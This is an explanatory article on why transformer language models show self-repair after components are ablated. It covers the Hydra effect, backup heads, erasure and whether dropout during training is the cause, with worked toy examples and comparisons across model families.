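# Why language models develop self-repair during training

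## What self-repair is and what an account of its origin must explain

When a researcher removes one internal part of a trained language model and runs the model on a text, later parts often change their output in a way that makes up for some of the loss. This effect is called self-repair. It was first found in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out which parts of a neural network do what. Removing a part and watching the result is one of the field's basic methods, and self-repair makes it misleading because an important part can look dispensable. It is also far from obvious why training should leave a model with any response to losing a part, let alone a helpful one, since nobody removes parts from a model while it answers users.

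### From text to logits

Almost all current language models are transformers. Text enters a transformer as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti et al., 2024) describes the design in terms of a residual stream, a vector at each token position that starts as a numerical encoding of the token. Every layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result back to it. Later layers can cancel what earlier ones added only by adding its opposite.

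The first half of each layer is an attention layer, made up of several attention heads that work in parallel. A head gives each earlier position a weight and carries information from the heavily weighted ones into the stream at the current position. No other part of the model moves information between positions. The second half is an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons computes a single number from the stream, then adds a fixed vector scaled by that number back to the stream. A "component" is anything that adds to the stream, whether a head, a whole attention layer, an MLP layer or one neuron.

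After the last layer, a normalisation layer (LayerNorm or the simpler RMSNorm) rescales the stream to a standard size. A final matrix then turns the vector into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these logits to probabilities. Adding 1 to a token's logit multiplies its odds against any other token by about 2.7.

Since the stream is a sum, the logit of a token $t$ is a sum as well:

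$$\text{logit}(t) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\sum_i c_i \cdot w_t$$

Here $c_i$ is the output of component $i$ at the last position, $w_t$ is the direction for token $t$ in the final matrix, and $\sigma$ is the scale that the normalisation layer divides by. (The formula leaves out a constant and counts the initial encoding of the token as a component.) Each component's term is its direct effect on the token. A head with a direct effect of 0.5 on "baseball" raises that word's logit by half a unit through its own output alone. The split is exact only while $\sigma$ is fixed, and $\sigma$ depends on the whole stream, so removing one component slightly rescales the direct effects of all the others.

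### The measure

Ablating a component means replacing its output with something else while the rest of the model runs as usual. The replacement can be a vector of zeros (zero ablation), the component's average output over many texts (mean ablation) or its output on some other text (resample ablation). McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, favour resampling, which uses only values that the model produces naturally, whereas a vector of zeros may be unlike anything the later layers received in training.

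The direct effect estimates how much an ablation should lower the logit, assuming every other component keeps its original output. The total effect is how much the logit actually falls once everything downstream has recomputed from the altered residual stream. In a model that repairs itself, the total effect is smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be larger, because removing a component takes away its own contribution and also disturbs whatever later layers had built on it.

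Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, turn the gap into a number:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

The first term is the measured change in the logit of the correct next token. The second is the change in the ablated head's own direct effect, which is close to minus the original value because a head's output on an unrelated text seldom raises the same token's logit. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, its self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, which means that changes elsewhere in the model compensated for three fifths of the loss.

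A value of zero means that nothing compensated. A value greater than the original direct effect means that the logit of the correct token rose when the head was removed. If the head had been helping, a negative value indicates that later components did worse without it, and Rushing and Nanda distinguish this breakage from self-repair. They also acknowledge that the measure captures little about how well the network copes without heads that mainly supply information to later heads. Many heads work this way, and they have almost no direct effect to repair.

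### Whole layers, factual prompts

McGrath and colleagues studied a model with about seven billion parameters and 32 layers, built using the recipe for Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model. They gave it 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, typically something like the sport Honus Wagner played professionally. For each prompt, they ablated every attention layer and every MLP layer, one at a time, at the last token position. They did this by replacing the layer's output with its output on each of 15 other prompts and averaging the results. They tracked the logit of the token that the intact model ranked first.

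For most prompts and most layers, ablating a layer lowered the leading token's logit by less than the layer's direct effect. To find out why, McGrath and colleagues recomputed the direct effect of every later layer in the ablated model. In the examples they show, an attention layer shortly after the ablated one (layer 20, after an ablation at layer 18) contributed substantially more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one. Several late MLP layers also normally push the leading token's logit down, and after the ablation they pushed it down less.

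For each ablation, they then added up the changes in direct effect across all the later layers and compared the sum with the direct effect the ablation had removed. Compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit. On average, it fell short of full restoration at every layer past the thirteenth. The two quantities were most closely related at layer 23, where compensation explained 92% of the variance.

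That last figure measures how well the size of the loss predicts the response, and a perfectly predictable response could still restore only half of the loss. It is also weaker evidence for the Hydra effect than it looks, because at layer 23 nearly all of the response came from MLP layers that suppressed the token less. Earlier in the network, attention layers contributed more than MLP layers did. The relationship breaks down at both ends of the network, because the earliest layers have large total effects but hardly any direct effect, and the last ones have few layers after them that could respond.

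### Single heads, ordinary text

Deleting a whole attention layer is crude because it removes many heads at once, and factual prompts are a narrow sample of text. Rushing and Nanda therefore ablated heads one at a time and ran the models on ordinary text, using up to a million tokens from The Pile, the dataset used to train the Pythia models. They tested several sizes of Pythia as well as GPT-2 and Llama models. Any one head matters on only a small share of tokens, so to compare models, they used only the 2% of tokens on which each head had its largest direct effect.

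Repair was common among heads in the later layers of all three model families, but it was usually partial, and ablation still lowered the logit by a small but noticeable amount on average. Rushing and Nanda also plotted individual heads of Pythia-410M across 5,000 tokens each. Two of these heads appeared to be repaired on average, but the result varied from token to token. Ablating the same head could lower the correct token's logit by nearly the head's full direct effect, leave it unchanged, or raise it. Another head had a sizeable direct effect that showed no clear relation to how much the logit changed when the head was ablated.

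Rushing and Nanda had suspected that this kind of scatter, which McGrath and colleagues had also seen, arose because removing whole layers is so disruptive, but removing smaller components did not eliminate it. They conclude that no rule of the form "late heads recover 70%" can be right, and they doubt that self-repair has a single clean mechanism. They are also wary of using percentages at all, because the ratio of repair to loss can take almost any value on a token where the direct effect is close to zero.

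In Pythia-1B, the attention and MLP blocks in each layer run in parallel, so no later attention head or MLP can respond when a head in the last layer is ablated. Ablating some of these heads still changes the output less than their direct effects imply, and only the final normalisation can explain the difference.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) examines how far these findings extend to larger models. It uses a standard test sentence in which Mary and John go to the store and John gives a drink to someone. The correct continuation is "Mary", and the score is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". In each of six Pythia models, the researchers zeroed enough of the heads that supply the correct name to remove a direct contribution of 0.5 logits. The 410-million-parameter model recovered about 0.55 logits, slightly more than it had lost. The 12-billion-parameter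 model recovered only about a quarter of the loss, leaving it about 0.38 logits short.

In a closely related test, Pythia-6.9B recovered only about a third of its loss from ablation, compared with 70% in the Chinchilla-type model, which is nearly the same size. But the two studies ablated different units (whole layers in one, selected heads in the other), used different ablation methods, and tested different tasks, and repair is known to be sensitive to all three. It is therefore safer to conclude that seven-billion-parameter models have no single repair rate.

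### Three ways to lose a part and keep the answer

A model can still give the right answer after an ablation for different reasons, and an explanation of one may not explain the others. The simplest is passive redundancy, in which several components do the same job and the remaining ones continue unchanged. In active compensation, a later component contributes more because an earlier one is missing. In removed erasure, a later component normally cancels part of what an earlier one writes, and after the ablation it has nothing to cancel.

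McGrath and colleagues capture the last two in a toy model. Let $u$ be the contribution that the input calls for and $x$ the output of an early component, which equals $u$ when the model is intact. A later component computes some function $f$, and the output is

$$y = x + f(x, u)$$

Now set $x$ to zero. What must $f$ be for $y$ to stay the same? One solution is $f = -x$, which is erasure. The later component always cancels the earlier one, so $y$ is zero with or without the ablation. The other solution is a switch: $f = 0$ as long as $x = u$, and $f = u$ otherwise. The later component stays silent until the earlier one fails and then supplies the whole amount, so $y$ equals $u$ in both cases. Passive redundancy fits the same notation as $f = u$, whatever happens to $x$. With $u$ set to 1, the three cases look like this:

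| | Intact model | Early component ablated | Fall in the logit | Self-repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive redundancy | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Active compensation | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Removed erasure | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 | 1 |

Passive redundancy scores zero for self-repair. It can explain why a model still ranks the right token first after losing a head, since the other head's contribution remains, but not why the logit falls by less than the lost head's direct effect. Active compensation and removed erasure get the same score as each other, so telling them apart requires examining what the later component was doing in the intact model.

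Real cases are less extreme than the toy example. For instance, erasure is usually incomplete. In an example from Rushing and Nanda, an early component adds 1 to a logit, and a later component responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the early component removes both terms, so the logit falls by only 0.3, although the direct effect was 1. The difference of 0.7 is measured as self-repair, even though no other component has taken over the early component's function.

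The best-studied case of active compensation comes from GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019, on the sentences about Mary and John. Three heads do most of the copying of the right name to the output, and earlier research had identified eight backup heads that compensate when those three are removed. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this compensation in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. When they ablated the three heads, the margin between the two names fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct contribution of the backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. To test whether this rise affected the result, they ablated the three heads again while holding the backups at their outputs from the intact model. The margin dropped by a further 0.57, which showed that the rise was helping to preserve it. The rise also grew step by step as more of the three heads were ablated.

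Several mechanisms can operate in one ablation. When Gupta and colleagues zeroed ten name-fetching heads in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, the rest of the network restored 0.97 logits. Heads that normally suppress the answer accounted for 0.32 of this by suppressing it less. All other heads and MLP layers together supplied 0.51, and the final normalisation supplied the rest. The 0.51 is a net figure that combines components contributing more with components erasing less, so these measurements do not fully separate active compensation from removed erasure.

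The separation was arguably never sharp. An ablation shows the later component's behaviour at only two points, with the earlier signal $x$ present and with it removed. The function $f = u - x$ matches the switch at both points, giving 0 in the intact model and $u$ after the ablation, but it contains no switch and subtracts $x$ whatever its value.

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) tested whether later units switch on when a signal is damaged or respond to it in proportion. They had four models judge statements true or false, found the one or two neurons in each model that carried about half of the verdict, and weakened the signal in those neurons by degrees. A unit that switched on would show no change at first and then a jump. Of the 81 later units they examined, 68 responded reliably, and their responses were close to linear. In 52 of them, the response ran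 opposite to the signal. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that these units oppose the signal all the time, and that what looks like a rescue is their opposition easing as the signal weakens.

The evidence covers one task in those four models plus a check on GPT-2 Small, so it does not settle the question for every backup head. But anyone who claims that models contain dormant spares now has to show that the spares start responding only after the original head fails, and a before-and-after comparison cannot show that.

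### What an explanation has to fit

The first fact to explain is that self-repair is partial. If training had selected for robustness itself, we would need to explain why repair stopped at 70% in one model and a quarter in another. The amount of repair also varies from token to token for the same head, and it occasionally exceeds the effect that was lost. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model keeps a spare for each head, since a spare should contribute roughly what the original did.

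Self-repair also appears across model families. Chinchilla-type, Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models differ in their data, size and design details, so a cause specific to one laboratory's training recipe cannot explain it. In *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026) even call it universal in models trained on large bodies of natural language. Yet the response is often confined to a few later layers. When McGrath and colleagues removed one attention layer, a single later attention layer responded strongly, some MLP layers had less effect, and the other attention layers showed no apparent change. If every job were spread across the whole network, we would expect a more even response.

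The hardest fact to explain is that self-repair protects against damage that never occurs when the model is in use. The Chinchilla-type model was not deliberately exposed to such damage in training either, because it was trained without dropout, the practice of switching off random activations as a network learns. Training without dropout adjusts parameters to reduce the intact model's error in predicting the next token. A parameter that matters only when some component is missing has no effect on that error, so training has no signal for adjusting it. McGrath and colleagues write that robustness to an ablation that never happens "appears to be a waste of parameters", and they ask what other benefit it could confer.

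The objection that self-repair wastes parameters assumes that those parameters do nothing else, and some of the cases above cast doubt on that. The eight backup heads in GPT-2 Small add 0.57 to the margin even when the model is intact, and a component that erases does so every time the model runs. If the components that carry out repair also have a regular function, their parameters are not idle, and an account of self-repair's origin must explain why that function has the side effect of compensating for a missing component.

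## Dropout as the cause: training with parts missing

Dropout removes randomly chosen parts of a network at every training step, so a network that still works well without them reaches a lower training loss than one that does not. Ordinary training does not reward this ability. Dropout was also the first proposed cause of self-repair.

### How dropout works

Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012), in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, introduced dropout as a remedy for overfitting, in which a network fits accidents of its training examples and does worse on new ones. For each training example, the procedure draws a random mask over the network's units (the individual numbers that a layer computes). Each unit's output $h_i$ becomes zero with probability $p$, independently of the others. In the version that standard software uses, the surviving outputs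 grow by a factor of $1/(1-p)$:

$$\tilde h_i = \frac{r_i}{1-p}\,h_i, \qquad r_i = 0 \text{ with probability } p, \text{ otherwise } 1$$

The rescaling keeps each output's average unchanged. With $p = 0.1$, an output of 0.9 becomes 0 a tenth of the time and 1 the rest of the time, which averages 0.9. The network makes its prediction with the dropped outputs set to 0, and training adjusts the parameters to reduce that prediction's error. The next example gets a new mask. After training, the network runs without masks or rescaling, so every unit is active.

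Hinton and colleagues used $p = 0.5$ and halved the outgoing weights after training, instead of scaling up the remaining units during training. *Dropout* (Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues, 2014) treats the two methods as equivalent, given suitable learning rates and starting weights.

Dropout was meant to prevent co-adaptation, in which a unit is useful only in combination with particular other units. According to Srivastava and colleagues, co-adaptation arises because each parameter changes in whatever direction lowers the error given what all the other units are currently doing, so some units end up correcting the mistakes of others. Co-adapted units can fit the training data very well but fail on new data. Because dropout can remove any of the other units during training, each unit has to be useful in many different contexts.

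Srivastava and colleagues trained two networks, each with 256 hidden units, to reconstruct images of handwritten digits. Without dropout, the individual units did not seem to detect anything meaningful. When half of the units were dropped at each training step, the units detected edges, strokes and spots. The two networks reconstructed the images about equally well.

### The conjecture about GPT-2 Small

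Wang, Variengien and colleagues came upon self-repair while working out how GPT-2 Small completes the sentence about Mary and John (*Interpretability in the Wild*, 2022). They ablated the three name-copying heads at once to check for others like them, and were surprised that the margin between the two names fell by only 5%. *Copy Suppression* (2023), a later study of a single head in the same model, calls this the first known example of self-repair.

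They then searched the damaged model for heads with a direct effect on the answer and picked out the eight strongest as backup heads. Four of these closely resembled the original three even before the ablation. Two attended equally to both names and copied both, one favoured the first mention of the wrong name, and one seemed to track the subjects of clauses.

They hypothesise that the compensation is "caused by the use of dropout during training", so that the model "was optimized for robustness to dysfunctional parts". They did not test this, and they call for more work on the effect's origin. It is at least plausible that GPT-2 was trained with dropout. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* lists a default dropout rate of 0.1 in three places in the model, although these are the library's settings rather than OpenAI's record of the training run.

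In a footnote, Wang and colleagues doubt that gradient descent would select perfectly redundant parts. They think redundancy is more likely to appear when researchers study a narrow range of a model's behaviour. The varied behaviour of the eight backup heads fits this view, since heads that overlap on one kind of sentence may behave differently on others.

A small calculation shows why dropout and backup heads can coexist, even though they seem to conflict. Dropout's inventors wanted to stop units from relying on other units to correct their mistakes, and a backup head appears to do that kind of correcting.

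### Two components that must add up to 1

Suppose component A writes the number $a$, component B in a later layer writes $b$, and the output is their sum. The target is always 1, and the loss is the squared error. During training, dropout sets each component's entire output to zero with probability $p = 0.1$ and multiplies the remaining outputs by 1/0.9.

Masking leaves A's average contribution at $a$ but makes it vary, with a variance of $La^2$, where $L = p/(1-p)$, or about 0.11. If neither component reads the other's output, the expected loss is

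$$(1 - a - b)^2 + L\,(a^2 + b^2)$$

If A does the job alone, with $b = 0$, the best value of $a$ is 0.9, which scales up to 1 whenever A is not dropped. The loss is 0 with probability 0.9 and 1 with probability 0.1, so the expected loss is $p$, or 0.1.

Sharing the job between the two components works better. For a given sum, the penalty $L(a^2 + b^2)$ is smallest when the two shares are equal. The best share for each component is $1/(2+L)$, about 0.47, and the expected loss falls to $L/(2+L)$, about 0.053. This is passive redundancy, and half the answer survives when one component is missing.

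The same formula shows that dropout penalizes co-adaptation. If A writes 1.5 and B always subtracts 0.5, the pair's output is exactly right without dropout. With dropout, the pair's expected loss is 0.28, nearly three times that of A alone.

Now suppose B can read A's output. Dropout acts on A before B runs, so B receives $x$, which is 1 if A survived and 0 if it did not. If A writes 0.9 and B writes $0.9 \times (1 - x)$, then B adds nothing when A survives, and the output is already correct. When A is missing, B writes 0.9, which scales up to 1 if B survives. The pair fails only when both are missing, so the expected loss is $p^2$, or 0.01. No arrangement of two components can beat this, because the output is zero when both are missing, whatever the parameters are. If components could not read one another, it would take eleven of them, sharing the job equally, to reach the same loss.

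After training, nothing is masked or rescaled, and a researcher can ablate A and measure self-repair:

| | Training loss, $p = 0.1$ | Training loss, $p = 0$ | Output in use | Output with A ablated | Self-repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B share the job | 0.053 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0 |
| B reads A and fills the gap | 0.01 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.81 |

The outputs and self-repair are for networks trained with $p = 0.1$. The $p = 0$ column gives the best loss each arrangement can reach when trained without dropout. This loss is the same for all three, so training without dropout doesn't favour a backup.

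With dropout, the self-repairing arrangement performs much better. Dropout can therefore reward active compensation as well as passive redundancy, as Wang and colleagues' conjecture requires. This also resolves the apparent conflict with co-adaptation, because dropout penalises a pair that fails when either member is missing, and B's correction makes the pair fail less often.

The result depends on B coming later. Two units in the same layer compute at the same time, so neither can respond when the other is dropped, and dropout can only train them to share the job. In a transformer, a later head can respond because it reads a residual stream that already lacks whatever the mask removed.

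B's rule responds in proportion to what is missing, like most of the units Ahmad and colleagues measured. A switch would give exactly the same training loss. So even if dropout did produce backup heads, they would not necessarily be dormant in the intact model.

### Theory and experiments on small networks

The case in which A and B share the job is a miniature of a theorem. Mianjy, Arora and Vidal (2018), in *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout*, studied networks with one hidden layer and no nonlinearity, trained on squared error. They proved that training such a network with dropout amounts to minimising the ordinary loss plus a penalty:

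$$\lambda \sum_i \|u_i\|^2 \|v_i\|^2, \qquad \lambda = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here $v_i$ is the vector of weights coming into hidden unit $i$, $u_i$ is the vector of weights going out, and $\lambda$ is the $L$ of the example. The product $\|u_i\|\|v_i\|$ measures the unit's influence. For a fixed total, a sum of squares is smallest when the numbers being squared are equal, and Mianjy and colleagues show that all hidden units have the same influence at every global minimum. For networks whose incoming and outgoing weights are the same, this is also true at every local minimum, however low the dropout rate.

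Training experiments tested this result. In a network with two hidden units and a single number as input and output, dropout led to equal weights from different starting points. In larger networks with 20 or 80 hidden units, the differences in influence shrank to almost nothing, and did so faster at higher dropout rates.

The theorem makes precise the idea that dropout favors many minor contributors over a few important ones. However, it covers only networks with a single hidden layer, where no hidden unit comes after another, so these networks can develop passive redundancy but not active compensation.

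Other experiments measured the spreading directly. *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks* (2022) reports that dropout significantly increased the redundancy of the hidden layers in small networks that learned simple logic gates. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) compares image classifiers with and without dropout on half of the channels in one layer. With dropout, each unit carried less information about any particular class, so deleting one did less harm to the network's ability to classify any class.

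In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) argue that dropout encourages a network to make only enough copies of its information to survive the training masks. They trained networks with two hidden layers on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, at dropout rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Some networks were trained on the true labels and others on random labels, which a network can only memorise. They then set more and more units to zero.

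Both groups lost very little accuracy up to the dropout rate used in training. Beyond that rate, the memorising networks soon began to fail, as the argument predicts. The networks trained on true labels held up much better, and about equally well at all three rates.

That last result counts against dropout as an explanation, because if the masks caused the robustness, training with 30% of the units missing should have produced more of it than training with 10% missing. The experiment did not include a network trained without dropout, so it cannot show how much of the robustness would have developed anyway. A separate test in the same work suggests that other training choices matter. Image classifiers trained with batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activity using its average and spread over a batch of examples, withstood deletions much better than classifiers trained without it.

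Srivastava and colleagues gave a reason to doubt that dropout produces plain copies. They compare making many copies of a unit to repeating a message over a noisy line, which works but wastes capacity. Marshall and Kirchner develop the comparison in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory* (2024). A layer that stores information without redundancy loses a fraction $D$ of it at every dropout step, which leaves $(1-D)^N$ after $N$ steps. With $D = 0.1$ and ten steps, about 35% remains. A code with error correction can carry 90% through all ten steps.

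The protection takes up capacity that the network could have used for something else. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), dropout cut the number of distinct features that small networks represented by up to half, with the largest reductions in the narrowest networks. The paper's interpretation is that each feature has to occupy several neurons to survive, which leaves room for fewer features. The two-component example ignores this tradeoff because B has no other use. In a real model, training favors a backup only if it lowers the loss under dropout more than another use of the same parameters would.

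### Scattered coordinates and whole layers

The example also deletes whole components, which ordinary dropout almost never does. In GPT-2 Small, the residual stream has 768 coordinates at each token position. Residual dropout at a rate of 0.1 zeroes each coordinate of a layer's output independently before adding the output to the stream, so it removes about 77 scattered coordinates. To delete an attention layer's output, it would have to zero all 768, which has a probability of $10^{-768}$. It also never removes just one head, because it acts on the sum of all twelve heads in the layer.

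Dropping individual coordinates only slightly changes any one head's contribution. If a head's direct effect on a logit came equally from all 768 coordinates, the masks would make it fluctuate by about 1% (the square root of $L/768$), or more if some coordinates cancelled others. Deleting the whole head at the same rate would make its contribution fluctuate by 33%. Dropping individual coordinates therefore trains later layers on slightly noisy inputs, but almost never on inputs with a head missing.

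Attention dropout, another of GPT-2's dropout settings, comes closer to an ablation. It zeroes some of the weights that a head gives to earlier positions. Wang and colleagues found that the name-copying heads place an average of 0.59 of their attention on the right name. Zeroing that one weight stops the head from copying the name. At a dropout rate of 0.1, this happens to each of these heads about one time in ten, independently of the other heads. This is probably the best argument for the conjecture, although Wang and colleagues do not make it. It applies only to heads that attend mainly to one token, and it cannot explain why a model would compensate for the loss of an entire layer.

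Some training methods remove entire layers at random. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Networks with Stochastic Depth*, did this with residual networks for images, which add each block's output to a running total much as transformers do. For every batch of training examples, they switched off a random set of blocks and let the running total pass through those blocks unchanged. The chance that a block stayed on fell steadily from 1 at the input to 0.5 at the last block, so a network with 54 blocks trained with about 40 of them active on average. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour images, the error rate fell from 6.41% to 5.25%. Huang and colleagues wanted to train very deep networks faster and more reliably, and they used the full network after training.

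Fan, Grave and Joulin (2019), in *Reducing Transformer Depth on Demand with Structured Dropout*, applied the method to transformers as LayerDrop, this time so that layers could be removed after training. They trained a 16-layer language model in which each layer had a 20% chance of being absent at any step, then deleted every other layer. The remaining eight layers reached a perplexity of 20.78 on validation text (perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and lower is better). Further training improved this only to 20.56, so the model had already adapted almost completely to losing those layers. It tolerated the removal of far more layers than were usually missing during training, since at a drop rate of 20%, fewer than 1% of steps would have run with eight layers or fewer.

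Transformers trained without LayerDrop did poorly when layers were removed in the same way. Fan and colleagues attributed this to the models never having trained with layers missing. Even with LayerDrop, removing several consecutive layers did much more harm than removing alternate ones, and the layers nearest the input and output mattered most.

In *Don't Drop Dropout*, Elhoushi, Pretko and colleagues (2026) found the same dependence at a larger scale, in more than 2,400 training experiments on language models with up to 8.2 billion parameters. The average rate at which they dropped layers during training predicted how well the finished model tolerated skipped layers. In a comparison made before they tuned the schedule, dropping layers at a rate of 0.1 raised the validation loss of a 271-million-parameter model by about 3%.

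The closest equivalent for single heads is *Scheduled DropHead* (2020), which removes entire attention heads at random during training. This matches the ablations that reveal self-repair, and by the reasoning in the two-component example, it should strongly reward backups.

The experiments with missing layers show that training a network with large parts missing makes it tolerate their absence. But they measure the quality of the final predictions, not what each remaining layer contributes, so they do not distinguish later layers that compensate for a missing one from layers whose functions overlap. They are also weak evidence about GPT-2 Small, whose listed dropout settings include none for removing heads or layers, and even weaker evidence about the Chinchilla-type model in which McGrath and colleagues found self-repair without any dropout.

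## What models trained with and without dropout show

Self-repair can develop without dropout. McGrath and colleagues studied a model trained without ordinary dropout, stochastic depth or layer dropout, and found that when they ablated a layer, later layers still made up for much of the loss. The model is a strict test of whether dropout causes self-repair, because its training excluded the methods that delete whole layers, which most resemble an ablation, as well as the milder kind used in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues write that they "disprove" the conjecture that dropout was responsible.

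### Other models without dropout

The Pythia models also repair themselves. *Copy Suppression* describes them as trained without dropout, and why-how's *Why dropout disappeared from modern LLMs* reports that their released configuration sets attention and hidden dropout to zero. Rushing and Nanda found repair in Pythia using the same single-head ablations they used on GPT-2. Gupta and colleagues found that Pythia-410M recovered slightly more than it had lost, so strong repair doesn't require dropout either.

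Rushing and Nanda also found self-repair in Llama-7B, but its use of dropout is less well documented. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) note in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* that the model's developers do not report using dropout, which is weaker evidence than a statement that they used none. For GPT-2, Liu and colleagues give a dropout rate of 0.1, the same as the library default.

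Ahmad and colleagues found neurons that oppose an earlier signal in both the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral. Because the base versions already show this response, it cannot have originated in fine-tuning, where developers sometimes use dropout even if they left it out of the main training run.

Gong and colleagues provide some evidence that GPT-2's particular kind of repair, in which heads take over from other heads, also occurs in other models. The results above do not establish this. They studied induction heads, which continue a sequence that has appeared earlier in the text, in eight models outside the GPT-2 family. In each model, they removed a set of these heads and looked for others whose removal then did more damage than before. Adding the heads they found to the original set explained the model's behaviour better than adding the same number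 of random heads in all eight models. In a harder comparison, the heads they found did better than the model's next-strongest induction heads in only five of the eight.

### What "disproved" covers

Self-repair in a Chinchilla-type model trained without dropout refutes the claim that self-repair needs dropout. However, Wang and colleagues were trying to explain eight backup heads in GPT-2 Small, and we can't infer from the Chinchilla-type model whether GPT-2 Small would have developed those heads without dropout.

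Suppose some other cause makes every transformer recover 40% of a lost head's contribution, and dropout raises this to 60%. A researcher who tested one model trained with dropout and one trained without it would find self-repair in both. This would show that dropout isn't necessary for self-repair, but dropout would still account for a third of the repair in the model trained with it.

Even so, the conjecture that dropout caused the backup heads in GPT-2 Small is less plausible than it was in 2022. Something else must cause self-repair in the models trained without dropout, and there is no obvious reason why GPT-2 would lack that cause. If GPT-2 had the same cause, that may be enough to explain the backup heads.

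McGrath and colleagues suggest a similar alternative to the original idea. If gradient descent occasionally broke a component during training, this would act as a kind of "natural dropout", and networks that could cope with the breakage would do better. They stress that this is conjecture.

Dropout might also change how a model repairs itself without changing how much it does so, but the evidence is thin. Ahmad and colleagues checked ten heads in GPT-2 Small and found that seven responded in proportion to the signal they were opposing, much as neurons did in the four newer models. So GPT-2 doesn't seem to have developed a switch-like response. But dropout would not necessarily produce one, since in the two-component example a proportional backup gives the same training loss as a switch.

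### Stronger copy suppression in GPT-2

One comparison, between GPT-2, which was trained with dropout, and Pythia, which was not, does fit the idea that dropout strengthens self-repair. *Copy Suppression* reports that copy suppression occurs in Pythia but is weaker there than in GPT-2. In copy suppression, a head lowers the logit of a token that earlier components predict and that already appears in the text. This contributes to self-repair because ablating the earlier components also removes the suppression.

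GPT-2 and Pythia differ in another way that could produce the same result. GPT-2 has tied embeddings, so it uses one matrix both to encode tokens and to score them at the output, while Pythia uses a separate matrix for each. With tied embeddings, the encoding of the current token points in roughly the direction that raises that token's logit, so the model starts out biased towards repeating the token it has just read. Heads that suppress repetition would help correct this bias.

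*Copy Suppression* offers this as one of several speculative theories. The strongest suppressing heads it found were in GPT-2 Small and Stanford's GPT models, all of which have tied embeddings. The theory can't explain why Pythia has such heads, but it could explain why GPT-2's are stronger. In that case, dropout would have nothing to do with the difference.

### The missing cancellation in GPT-2 and Phi

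A more recent finding suggests the opposite of the original conjecture. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors that neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of the seven model families they tested (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), each layer tends to cancel part of what the previous layer added. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' outputs is about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means pointing in opposite directions. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models do not show this pattern.

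Patrawala and colleagues suggest that the absence may come from the architecture. Phi-3 is based on Llama 2, but it has dropout blocks after its attention and MLP layers, as GPT-2 does. If so, dropout would discourage cancellation, and therefore also the self-repair that occurs when an ablation removes both a signal and its cancellation.

Patrawala and colleagues don't explain why dropout would have this effect, but the two-component example suggests a possible reason. There, writing 1.5 and always subtracting 0.5 gave an expected loss of 0.28 under dropout, nearly three times that of a single component. If the later component instead reads what the earlier one wrote and subtracts a third of it, it also cancels a third of the dropout noise, and the expected loss falls to about 0.14. Patrawala and colleagues found that the correction does track the previous layer's output in this way, so the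 smaller figure is the relevant one. Dropout would penalize this kind of cancellation slightly, which might not be enough to prevent it.

GPT-2 has more copy suppression than Pythia, which is also a problem for this account. Copy suppression is a form of cancellation, so GPT-2 should have less of it if dropout discouraged cancellation in general. Dropout might affect only neighbouring layers, or tied embeddings might outweigh its effect in GPT-2, but nobody has tested either explanation.

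Phi may have been trained without dropout. Its architecture has dropout blocks, but they do nothing if their rates are zero. Copies of the Phi-3-mini configuration on Hugging Face set the residual, embedding and attention dropout rates to 0.0, and a copy of the Phi-4-mini configuration there sets the residual and embedding rates to 0.0. Microsoft could have trained with rates other than the published ones. But if the rates were zero throughout training, GPT-2 is the only one of the seven families known to have used dropout, and Phi becomes a counterexample, because it lacks the cancellation even though it had no dropout to prevent it.

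| Model | Dropout in training | Basis for the entry | Compensation or cancellation found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.1 | Liu and colleagues; library default | Backup heads and strong copy suppression; neighbouring layers do not cancel |
| Chinchilla-type, 7 billion parameters | None, including layer dropout | McGrath and colleagues | Hydra effect; less suppression by late MLP layers after ablation |
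| Pythia | None | *Copy Suppression*; released configuration, according to why-how | Repair of single heads; weaker copy suppression |
| Llama | None reported for the original Llama; Llama 3 unconfirmed | Liu and colleagues | Repair of single heads in Llama-7B; opposing neurons and cancelling neighbours in Llama 3 |
| Gemma, Mistral, Qwen | Unconfirmed | | Opposing neurons; neighbouring layers cancel |
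| OLMo | Unconfirmed | Patrawala and colleagues give no setting | Neighbouring layers cancel |
| Phi | Probably none | Rates of zero in copies of released configurations | Neighbouring layers do not cancel |

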